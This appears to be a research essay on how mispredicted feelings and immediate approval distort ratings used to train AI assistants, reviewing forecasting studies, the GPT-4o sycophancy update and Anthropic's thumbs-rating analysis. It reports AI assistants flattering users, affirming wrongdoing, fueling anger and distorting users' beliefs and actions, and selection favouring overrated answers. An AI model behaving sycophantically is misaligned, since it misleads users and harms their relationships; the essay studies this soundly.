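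Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked hospital visitors to name a personal event that was almost certain to happen in four weeks' time. Each person was randomly assigned to name a good event or a bad one. The events ranged from a grandson's first birthday to telling relatives about a poor diagnosis. The 295 participants analyzed forecast how they would feel about the event on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), then rated it by telephone within eight hours of its happening. They forecast 7.0 on average and reported 7.5. People felt better than they had forecast about both kinds of event, and the error was larger for bad events. If the woman forecast this way, she would underrate a risky move, since its good outcome would be better than she expects and its bad outcome less bad. But these events were nearly certain, so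 the study doesn't show how people forecast a gamble.

Other evidence is mixed. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted. In a second study, students who got higher marks than they expected felt less joy than they had predicted and, if anything, slightly more regret. Someone who made the same error about a gamble would overrate it. Fears about a new job may be more exaggerated than hopes for it, but we can't assume this is true of every risky choice.

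### Choosing the best of many answers

With only two answers, a forecasting error does harm only if it changes which one scores higher. Training involves far more than two answers, and some developers have a model write a batch and keep only the highest-scoring one.

An answer can get the highest forecast because it is good or because people overrate it, and the winner among many answers is usually both good and overrated. Suppose that later values are normally distributed across answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the errors specific to each answer are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and are independent of the values, and that $b$ is 1. The table shows the average results when a developer keeps the answer with the highest forecast.

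| Answers to choose from | Later value of the top-rated answer | Error in its rating | Later value of the best answer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

On average, the forecasting error is zero for an answer picked at random and nearly two standard deviations for the top-rated answer of a hundred, although the raters are no worse at forecasting. The top-rated answer is still good, and choosing from a hundred gives a better answer than choosing from ten. But the winner's rating makes it look twice as good as it is, and it falls further short of the best available answer as the number of answers grows.

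Which answer wins depends on how much the forecasting errors vary between answers. If their standard deviation is twice that of the later values, the top-rated answer of a hundred has, on average, a later value of 1.12 and an error of 4.49. A shift $a$ that applies to every answer doesn't change which one wins, because it changes all the scores equally.

In practice the errors are systematic. When a reward model learns from many people, errors that only one rater makes mostly average out, leaving those that many raters make about the same kind of answer. If vivid descriptions of a promotion reliably make people expect to enjoy it more than they will, training can make every answer about a job offer more vivid, and keep doing so after the vividness has stopped helping anyone, in much the same way that Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

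### Comparing ratings from different conversations

A shared exaggeration is harmless when a user compares two answers to the same question, but it can mislead a developer who compares ratings from different conversations, because $a$ and $b$ may differ between conversations.

Thumbs ratings are the simplest case. Suppose people press thumbs-up when they forecast that an answer will be worth at least 3 points to them. The advice about the job offer will be worth 1 point, but people exaggerate their feelings about jobs threefold, so they forecast 3 points and press thumbs-up. They correctly forecast that a spreadsheet formula will be worth 2 points, so it gets no thumbs-up, even though it is worth more than the advice.

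Forecasting errors could affect which version of an assistant a developer releases. Suppose a new version is warmer and more emphatic. It makes advice about people's lives 1 point more valuable and practical answers 2 points less valuable. If users ask for both kinds of help equally often, they are worse off overall. But if they exaggerate the first effect threefold and judge the second correctly, their ratings rise by 3 for life advice and fall by 2 for practical answers. The new version then appears better, even though every user ranked the old and new answers to her own question correctly.

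Paired comparisons remove the shift $a$, since both answers are about the same question, but not the stretch $b$. Suppose 62% of raters would prefer the better of two answers if they didn't exaggerate. If exaggeration makes the gap between the answers look three times as large and the random error in raters' judgments stays the same, about 82% will prefer it. A reward model then learns a score gap three times as large, and training gives that much more weight to pleasing people on the subject they exaggerate. In their analysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same message, which removes the shift but not the stretch.

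### Ranking people and ranking options

Most research on affective forecasting measures the size of the error. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) also looked at rank order, in a meta-analysis that used the raw data from earlier studies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they included only studies in which the same people forecast and later reported their feelings about the same event. This left 11 articles, with 16 studies and 1,074 participants.

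Forecasts of feelings can be accurate in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close forecasts come to later feelings, and people do badly on it. Relative accuracy is whether the people who forecast the strongest feelings are the ones who later have them, and people do better on this. Suppose one student expects to feel awful about failing a test and feels fairly bad, while another expects to feel fairly bad and is only slightly upset. Both overestimated how bad they would feel, but their forecasts put them in the right order. Gosling suggests that a clinic could use such forecasts to decide which patients need a counsellor when they receive the result of an HIV test.

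A woman choosing between two answers needs to rank her own options, and she can get that ranking wrong even if forecasts rank people perfectly, which is what a clinic needs. In this invented example, three women each forecast how happy they would be if they moved and if they stayed.

| | Forecast for moving | Later, if she moved | Forecast for staying | Later, if she stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
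| Ann | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Beth | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For both moving and staying, Ann forecasts the most happiness and would have the most, while Carla forecasts the least and would have the least, so relative accuracy is perfect. Yet all three women would choose to move, though they would be happier if they stayed. Christophe and Hansenne describe the meta-analysis as showing that people accurately predict which events will make them happy and which unhappy, but comparing people with one another cannot establish that. Their own study has a similar limit. Forecasts were strongly correlated with later feelings, but about half of the participants had named a good event and the rest a bad one, so simply knowing that a birthday is nicer than a poor diagnosis would have helped produce the correlation.

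Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, measured both how close people's forecasts were on average and how well they predicted differences between people. They surveyed 202 American adults within about a week of the attacks and again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each survey, participants rated their sadness, fear, anger and other feelings about the attacks on a five-point scale, and in all but the last they also predicted their ratings for around the time of the next survey. Average forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were only 0.13 points too low after one year and 0.16 points too high after seven. When one person forecast negative feelings a point stronger than another's, that person later reported feelings that were on average 0.61 points stronger after one year and 0.84 points stronger after seven.

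One result is closer to the woman's problem because it is about the order of two feelings. Just after the attacks, participants felt about as much fear as anger. They correctly predicted that their fear would fade faster. They expected their anger to be 0.50 points stronger than their fear a year later, and it was 0.52 points stronger.

Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey completed all four, so these people may have been unusually good forecasters or unusually attached to the subject. They also had an easier task than the woman does, because they were asked how they would feel about an event that had already happened. Levine and colleagues found that people answer this kind of question most accurately.

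*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* offers the most direct evidence on whether people can rank their own experiences. In one study, 209 people forecast their feelings for the coming week and for each following day, then rated how they felt nine times a day and again every evening. In another, 69 people each day for two weeks named an upcoming unpleasant event and forecast how they would feel about it. People could tell when a day or an event would make them feel better or worse than usual, and they misjudged the level of their feelings only slightly.

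That is encouraging for advice about small matters, such as whether to go to a party on a work night. But people predicting an ordinary day have lived through many like it and know what is scheduled, such as a dentist's appointment on Monday, whereas the woman has never lived in the new city. People in a study of ordinary days also don't have to choose between options, and the errors that favour one option tend to arise when people imagine options side by side.

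### Decisions by coin toss

To test whether people rank big decisions correctly, a researcher would need to know what would have happened if those people had chosen otherwise. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, came close to this by persuading people to let a coin decide.

Levitt, an economist, set up a website in 2013 for people who were struggling with a decision. They chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and said how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin, and in most cases heads meant making the change and tails meant carrying on. It urged people to follow the result within two months. The site collected 22,511 usable results in about a year. Two and six months after each toss, Levitt surveyed the participants and the friends or relatives whom about 30% of them had named.

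He used ratings from people outside the experiment to separate important decisions, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or moving, from less important ones, such as going on a diet or dyeing one's hair. For important decisions, heads raised the chance of making the change by about 11 percentage points.

This small effect makes it possible to estimate what the change did to people's happiness. People who make a change may differ in many ways from people who don't, but those who got heads differ from those who got tails only by chance. At six months, heads had raised average happiness by roughly 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. If heads affected happiness only by leading people to make the change, the 11 in a hundred who changed because of it must account for the whole rise. The estimated effect on them is therefore

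$$\frac{0.24}{0.112} \approx 2.15 \text{ points}.$$

| Important decisions | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness of people who changed, compared with those who did not | +0.78 | +1.01 |
| Estimated effect of changing because of the coin | +0.55 | +2.15 |
| 95% margin of error of that estimate | ±0.97 | ±1.28 |

Economic theory predicts that people who are torn between two options, and judge them correctly, will on average be equally well off with either. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about changing their lives.

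In the error model, a torn person has roughly equal forecasts for the two options. If changing later proves to be worth about two points more, her forecasts must have underrated it by about two points relative to not changing, taking $b$ as 1. This is a large error, and it suggests that if the woman rates "go" and "stay" nearly equally, "go" may be the better answer.

The estimate is unreliable, however, because it divides the difference between heads and tails by a small number, which magnifies any error in that difference about ninefold. For quitting a job, the estimated effect is 5.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5. For moving, the decision most like the woman's, the coin made almost no difference to what people had done after two months. The six-month estimate of 3.2 points has a margin of error of more than 5, so we can conclude almost nothing from it.

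The calculation also assumes that the toss had no other effect on happiness. Someone who gets heads and stays in her job may spend months wondering what she missed, and someone who gets tails may feel relieved that the matter is settled. Either effect would change the estimate.

The participants were volunteers and not typical. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were fans of *Freakonomics*, and they were willing to toss a coin over a marriage or a career. They may have been people who put off changes for too long. Levitt replies that the benefits should then have appeared within two months. The reply is weak, because people who leave a job or a partner often have a bad few months first.

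Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six. The second number is lower partly because the experiment ended before some people were due their second survey. According to friends and relatives, people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to reply than people who hadn't (86% to 81% at two months, and 75% to 68% at six). Levitt calculates that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at two months, and 25–30% at six. The happiness results would have been distorted more seriously if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails had been especially likely to reply, but he found no sign of this.

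Friends' reports of participants' happiness agreed well with the participants' own. This is evidence against people who had made a change exaggerating how well it had gone. But it only supports the simple comparison between people who changed and people who did not, because too few friends replied to check the estimated effect of the coin.

The study's larger gap for affective forecasting is that Levitt did not ask people how happy they expected to be. Some may have known that they would be happier without their partner but hesitated for their children's sake. Others may have misjudged how quickly they would find another job, which is a factual error. The study is decent evidence that people torn over a decision underrate change as a route to happiness, but it can't show how much of that comes from mispredicting feelings.

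Levitt's coin-toss study collected a hindsight judgement by asking participants at two months whether they had made the correct decision, scoring yes as 1, no as 0 and any other answer as 0.5. Among people facing important decisions, making a change because of the coin raised this score by an estimated 0.46, although it had not yet clearly raised their happiness. Making a less important change raised the score by an estimated 0.29, but those people were no happier at either two or six months. A developer who asked users whether an assistant's advice had been right could therefore get a different answer from one who asked how happy they were.

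## Users' ratings of AI assistants at the time and afterwards

Levitt's participants judged their own decisions. To find out how ratings of an assistant's advice change, researchers would need to have users rate an answer, act on it, and rate it again later. Only a few studies come near this, and their results need careful interpretation because a rating can fall for different reasons. Suppose the woman follows the "go" answer and later marks it down. She may have mispredicted how she would feel, or the answer may have contained a false fact, such as a wrong tax rate. She may also suffer a harm that she never connects with the advice, such as a friendship that fades because the answer made her think less about keeping in touch, in which case her later rating stays high.

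### Rating the same answer twice

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected two ratings of the same answers with a browser extension called BITE. When someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, homework or relationships, a pop-up lets them rate the answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm. The extension then checks their Gmail for an email on the same topic that shares many words with the conversation. When it finds one, a second pop-up shows them the original exchange and lets them say whether it influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. The second rating follows a real event, whereas other researchers have simulated the outcome for raters.

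Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The table shows how the ratings of those 71 conversations changed. A rise in harmfulness means the answer seemed worse the second time.

| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
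| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five averages got worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and barely. Even if nothing had changed, five independent tests would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Participants also rated helpfulness, the closest of the six questions to ordinary approval, but the published table of changes omits it.

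Twenty-nine clarity ratings fell and none rose. If each conversation counted as separate evidence, the p-value would be far below one in ten thousand. The published p-value is 0.068, which is what the usual approximate formula gives for only four changes, all of them decreases, so Gebreegziabher and colleagues presumably averaged each participant's changes before testing them. That would be the right procedure, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, but it leaves at most eight data points.

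The scale itself may explain some of the pattern. Participants probably gave most answers a high mark for clarity and the lowest mark for harm the first time, so if they were a little careless the second time, almost any change would be for the worse. Carelessness doesn't explain everything, though, because the clarity ratings that fell dropped by nearly two points on average.

The study also had no comparison group that rated answers again without having used them. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice, and asking people whether they would rate something differently may encourage them to do so. One participant's view of the assistant changed partly because she was in the study. She said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her, and she concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high".

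About 69% of the conversations were about homework, 9.6% about shopping, 7% about productivity and 5.8% about travel. Conversations about jobs and relationships were rarer. Students soon find out whether help with an assignment was any good, and their approval probably never depended much on predicting how they would feel. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to follow decisions about careers or money.

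The reasons participants gave were mostly about facts. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, until one told her the policy had been repealed. Another used a suggested itinerary to choose sights and hotels but found its prices less reliable. A third looked up academic papers after discussing a school project and raised his rating for relevance from "very" to "extremely".

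The closest example of a mispredicted feeling comes from a participant who found a recipe's instructions confusing, had to turn to YouTube, and ended up with a worse meal than she had expected. She may have misjudged how much she would enjoy the dish, or the recipe may have been bad. The recipe conversation wasn't among those she had rated.

BITE therefore gives weak evidence that people trust answers less after two days, and almost none about affective forecasts. It also could not have detected a reversal, because participants rated only one answer to each request and a reversal involves two.

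### Thumbs before and after regret

Anthropic has far more ratings but much less information about each. When a Claude user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation along with the rating. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 563,612 such interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on him, declare someone's partner toxic, or write every message for a user to copy and send to a romantic interest.

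Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues reason that ratings should be lower if users noticed and disliked such answers. They found the same pattern across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

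Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and above average for those with signs of distorted beliefs. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says a core part of the problem is the gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards.

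The low ratings after regret are close to hindsight judgements. The classification covered the conversation up to the rated message, so users counted as regretting something had already said so when they gave the rating. A typical case would be someone who sends a message Claude drafted, comes back upset, and presses thumbs-down.

But the comparison is between different people. Nobody knows how the disappointed users would have rated the draft before they sent it, or whether the users who liked their drafts came to regret them. The classifier also found distorted actions partly by looking for regret, so low ratings among those conversations are to be expected and don't show how often users change their minds.

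The number of users who have regrets is hard to estimate. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted action in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, and signs of distorted belief in 0.048%, or about 720. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. People who press the thumbs buttons aren't typical users, and they probably press them more when an answer is especially good or bad.

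Some of the regret may come from affective forecasting errors. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "I regretted it instantly". If a user regretted a message before any reply arrived, she hadn't learned anything new about the recipient, and she may have misjudged how she would feel after sending it. This resembles the woman's blunt draft to her manager. But a reply can arrive within seconds, and a language model wrote the summaries to protect users' privacy, so their phrases aren't exact quotations. The word "instantly" therefore can't establish that the regret came before a reply. Other users in the summary said that the messages had felt like "playing someone else's game", which suggests that the words didn't fit their values.

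Distorted value judgements are harder still to interpret. In Anthropic's example, someone deciding whether to quit a job talks to Claude and then gives more weight to titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment they really value. This could equally be the focusing illusion, in which case the extra weight on pay may fade once the person has other things to think about. A classifier limited to the conversation can't distinguish between an assistant changing someone's values and just directing their attention.

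Sharma and colleagues describe about fifty cases of distorted belief, in which people came to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that dead acquaintances were alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most went on believing. If asked for a rating a month later, they would probably have given another thumbs-up, because a delay only helps if something happens in the meantime to show users their mistake.

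Sharma and colleagues also tested whether users like such conversations by comparing each subject's monthly share of rated conversations with the monthly rate of potentially distorting ones. Over about 14 months, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are little evidence of what users like. Distorting conversations became more common during the period, while mental health's share of the ratings grew and software's shrank, and any two series that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated, whatever the cause. Sharma and colleagues warn that some correlations could be positive even if users disliked such conversations in every subject.

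### Flattering advice and quarrels

The thumbs data can't show whether agreeable answers cause higher ratings, because Claude's answers depended on what each user said. Experiments can show this by giving people agreeable or disagreeable answers at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

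The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of their examples, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

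In a preprint from October 2025, Cheng and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, read an AI answer that either took the narrator's side or didn't, and then answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 participants discussed a past quarrel of their own for eight rounds with an AI model adjusted to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic answers changed participants' responses on seven-point scales, compared with the non-sycophantic answers.

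| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

All six differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were weaker when people discussed their own quarrels, presumably because they already had opinions about them. The results are still strong evidence that agreement by itself raises immediate approval, at least for advice about quarrels.

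The experiments provide less evidence about whether participants were wrong to approve. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the answers and reported only how willing they were to apologise, so nobody knows who apologised or how it went. In the imagined quarrels, outsiders had at least judged the narrator to be at fault. In the real ones, participants had only picked a conflict that resembled one of four common scenarios, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately chosen ambiguous situations. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the sycophantic model was correct to support them.

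Someone who refuses to apologise may be mispredicting how she will feel, either by expecting an apology to be more humiliating than it would be or by not expecting to miss her friend. But Cheng and colleagues measured participants' judgements about who was right, which depend on facts about the quarrel and on moral standards. They did not ask participants to predict their feelings.

Their analysis of the conversations suggests a cause. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than the other model did, and was less likely to discuss how that person might see things. The "go" answer similarly leaves out the woman's friends, but in the study the missing information affects a moral judgement more than a forecast. Cheng and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they present it only as a possible explanation.

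Unnoticed harm is the most worrying possibility, because later ratings wouldn't reveal it. Suppose a user takes an assistant's advice not to apologise to a friend, who gradually stops calling. Two years later, she may remember that the advice helped her stand up for herself. She can't compare her life with the one in which she apologised, and the assistant has given her a story in which the friend was to blame. Her hindsight rating would then be as high as her immediate one, and both would be misleading.

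### From ratings to training

If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, an assistant trained on those ratings should become more agreeable. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI has described how immediate approval affected both the update's training and the decision to release it.

OpenAI suspected that several training changes had contributed to the sycophancy, including the use of thumbs data, new use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. It did not report testing the update without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data.

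Immediate approval played a clearer role in the release decision. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and its other tests looked good. It judged a small trial with users by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and how much people used the model. It released the model because users responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The experts' doubts turned out to be better evidence than the users' ratings, although the experts had not waited to see any consequences either.

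OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Two days is long enough for users to notice that an assistant praises everything, but too short for people to discover that they mispredicted their feelings about a new job or a divorce. A compliment on one answer is pleasant, but people who get one on every answer may realise that the compliments mean nothing. This suggests, though it is an inference, that users' feelings about each answer were accurate at the time, and that they later learned how indiscriminately the assistant gave praise.

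Affective forecasting errors may still have played a part for some users. The faults OpenAI listed included "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". An assistant that does this puts users in the position of the angry woman with her two drafts. But OpenAI published no later ratings from the same users, so readers cannot check whether they came to regret anything. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but did not say how it would measure it.

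Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models (which it calls preference models) also favours answers that could distort users' judgement. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending with a request such as "just tell me what to do", and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a distorting answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model marked which answers supported a distortion.

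Sharma and colleagues then kept the highest-scoring answer from each batch, as some developers do, and repeated this with larger batches. As the batches grew, the share of distorting answers among the winners would rise if the preference model favoured them and fall if it penalised them, but it changed little. For comparison, they also made selections that always favoured, or always avoided, distorting answers.

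This preference model therefore favoured distorting answers less than the thumbs ratings might suggest. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have partly offset users' immediate liking for distorting ones. But it didn't protect users either, since distorting answers were about as common after it was used as before. Both conclusions are tentative, because the conversations were artificial and the marking was unreliable. The marking model sometimes judged two similar answers differently for no apparent reason, which would make any preference in the preference model's scores harder to detect.

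Some of the answers that counted as distorting look harmless. In one example, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by early afternoon, is too tired to think, and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One answer tells the user to eat at once, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best, and ends with a question. The preference model scored the first answer 0.98 points higher. If its scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap amounts to a prediction that about 73% of raters would prefer the first answer. The user might well still prefer it that evening, after finishing the report.

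In another example, the assistant itself makes an affective forecast. A user has drafted a message to a roommate who keeps paying the bills late, but now worries that sending it will make the rest of the lease awkward. One answer urges the user to send it and promises that "you'll feel relieved that you advocated for yourself". The other makes a similar case for speaking up, but ends by asking what the user is afraid the roommate will say. The preference model scored the first answer 0.40 points higher, which by the same formula means about 60% of raters would prefer it.

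Sharma and colleagues chose these examples because the distorting answer scored higher, so the examples don't show how often that happens. The two answers to the roommate question also differ in several ways, so the promise of relief may not have affected the score. But a promise like this can raise an immediate rating by making the user expect to feel better, and the user gives that rating before finding out whether the relief comes.

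## Mood during AI conversations and well-being weeks later

The woman with the job offer may feel better after an evening of talking it over with an assistant, then feel much as usual by the end of the week. Two large trials that followed people for weeks after they talked to AI systems found something similar. A mood that fades is a forecasting error only if the person expected it to last.

### Why a good mood is not a forecast

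Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people talk to a chatbot and 193 write journal entries on the same set of topics. The people who chatted were happier afterward than those who wrote, especially if the topic was something like depression or guilt. The chatbot echoed the tone of people's messages but stayed a little more positive, and people's messages gradually became more positive too.

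These people reported how happy they were at that moment, and nothing that happens later can make such a report wrong. Let $m_0$ be someone's mood right after a chat, $m_t$ her mood some days later, and $f_t$ the mood she predicted for that day. Then

$$\text{fading} = m_0 - m_t, \qquad \text{forecasting error} = f_t - m_t.$$

If the woman's mood is 7 out of 10 after the chat and 5 on Thursday, it has fallen 2 points. If she predicted 5 for Thursday, she made no error. If she predicted 7, she was 2 points too hopeful, and if she predicted 4, she was 1 point too gloomy. A researcher who records only the 7 and the 5 can't tell whether her prediction was right.

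A good mood can still cause a forecasting error. Projection bias would lead a cheerful person to overestimate how much she will enjoy the new city, and she might then rate the "go" answer too highly. But she might also rate it highly just because she liked the conversation, as Meta's users presumably did when they put hearts on warm farewells. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask people what they expect to feel.

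### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend by altering the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Adding a certain pattern to that activity made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The team made five versions this way and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional subjects such as health and relationships, and the other half discussed government policy.

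Participants who discussed emotional subjects rated their mood before and after each conversation. The friendly versions left them 2.5 points more positive than the distant ones on a 100-point scale (margin of error about 1.2). This benefit wore off over the month, as mood after talking to a friendly version fell by 0.12 points a session, or a little over 2 points in total, while mood after talking to a distant one did not change reliably.

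Everyone also rated the chatbot after each conversation. At the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings of the friendly versions and half from rising ratings of the distant ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the friendly and distant versions.

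Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, of the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of friendly behaviour in the long run. In their data, the preference for friendly versions was weaker after four weeks, but people still found those versions more engaging. A developer relying on first-day ratings would therefore have chosen the same version but overestimated how strongly people would prefer it.

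The effect of conversation topic came closer to a reversal. People initially rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging in emotional conversations than in political ones, but this lead shrank by about 0.22 points each session. At that rate, emotional conversations were about 1.6 points behind by the last session. Averaged over the month, people also rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful when they discussed their feelings with it.

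Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and the team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The friendly versions did no better than the distant ones on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that an average benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation would probably have shown up.

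That comparison is between kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show whether regular chats help at all. To check that, Kirk and colleagues used a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot once and returned about a month later. People who had talked about their feelings for four weeks were no better off than people in this group who had done so once. This evidence is weaker because the team did not assign people to the two groups at random.

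The friendly versions made participants about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. In Kahneman's terms, its decision utility rose for these people while its experienced utility fell.

None of this shows that participants mispredicted anything. Users may be as bad at predicting when they will tire of a chatty assistant as people were with ice cream and music, but Kirk and colleagues did not ask them to predict this. The closest participants came to making an affective forecast was saying at the end how much they expected to miss the chatbot, and the trial stopped before anyone could check whether they did. The later ratings aren't hindsight judgements either, because on day twenty people rated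 that day's conversation, not the one from day one.

### Following the advice and feeling no different

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied advice instead of companionship. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships and got advice from the model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation and right after it, and about 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later.

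In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed some suggestion from the chatbot. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about careers (64.8%) than about health (73.0%). The team also had a language model judge how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice would be, and people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. Given these figures, the woman might well act on an assistant's advice about the job.

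Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had received advice scored 0.09 below people who had talked about hobbies. This difference is small, because one unit on such a score is normally about the typical spread between people. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. Advice doesn't seem to have harmed a subgroup either, as about 6–8% of participants developed worse symptoms of depression or anxiety whichever conversation they had had.

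Talking about a troubled relationship is less fun than talking about gardening, but it did no worse on the later well-being scores and may still be worth doing. Anyone who judged these conversations only by mood on the day would conclude that the assistant should steer people towards their hobbies.

At the follow-up, the team asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This is close to a hindsight judgement. People who said they had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who said they had not. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group, so it is doubtful that the advice on personal problems had any particular effect. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, and that some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted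 to hear.

On the first day, participants had rated how valuable the advice was and whether they intended to follow it. Their intentions predicted fairly well whether they followed it, but nobody asked them how they expected to feel afterwards. A participant who updated her CV as advised and felt no happier three weeks later may not have expected to feel happier. Most career decisions also take longer than three weeks to affect how someone feels from day to day.

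### A breakup chatbot that did help

A trial of a specialised chatbot had more hopeful results. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 adults in Britain and America who had been through a breakup about a year and a half earlier, on average. They randomly assigned 121 to a single conversation, usually about 20 minutes long, with overit, a chatbot that runs on Claude. The other 133 only filled in surveys.

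The chatbot asks about the breakup, looks for a belief that may be keeping the person unhappy, questions the evidence for it, and gets the person to consider other explanations. The researchers point out that assistants trained on human ratings tend to agree with users, so a chatbot given a single set of instructions to both comfort and challenge people usually ends up only comforting them. They therefore gave the chatbot separate instructions for each phase of the conversation and used a second call to the model to check whether the chatbot had challenged the user's belief.

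Participants completed a 16-question scale of breakup distress at the start, seven days later and, for those who agreed, about a month later. Both groups averaged about 35 or 36 at the start. The table shows the average drop in distress among people who answered each follow-up.

| Fall in distress since the start | Chatbot | Surveys only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seven days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 |
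| After about a month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 |

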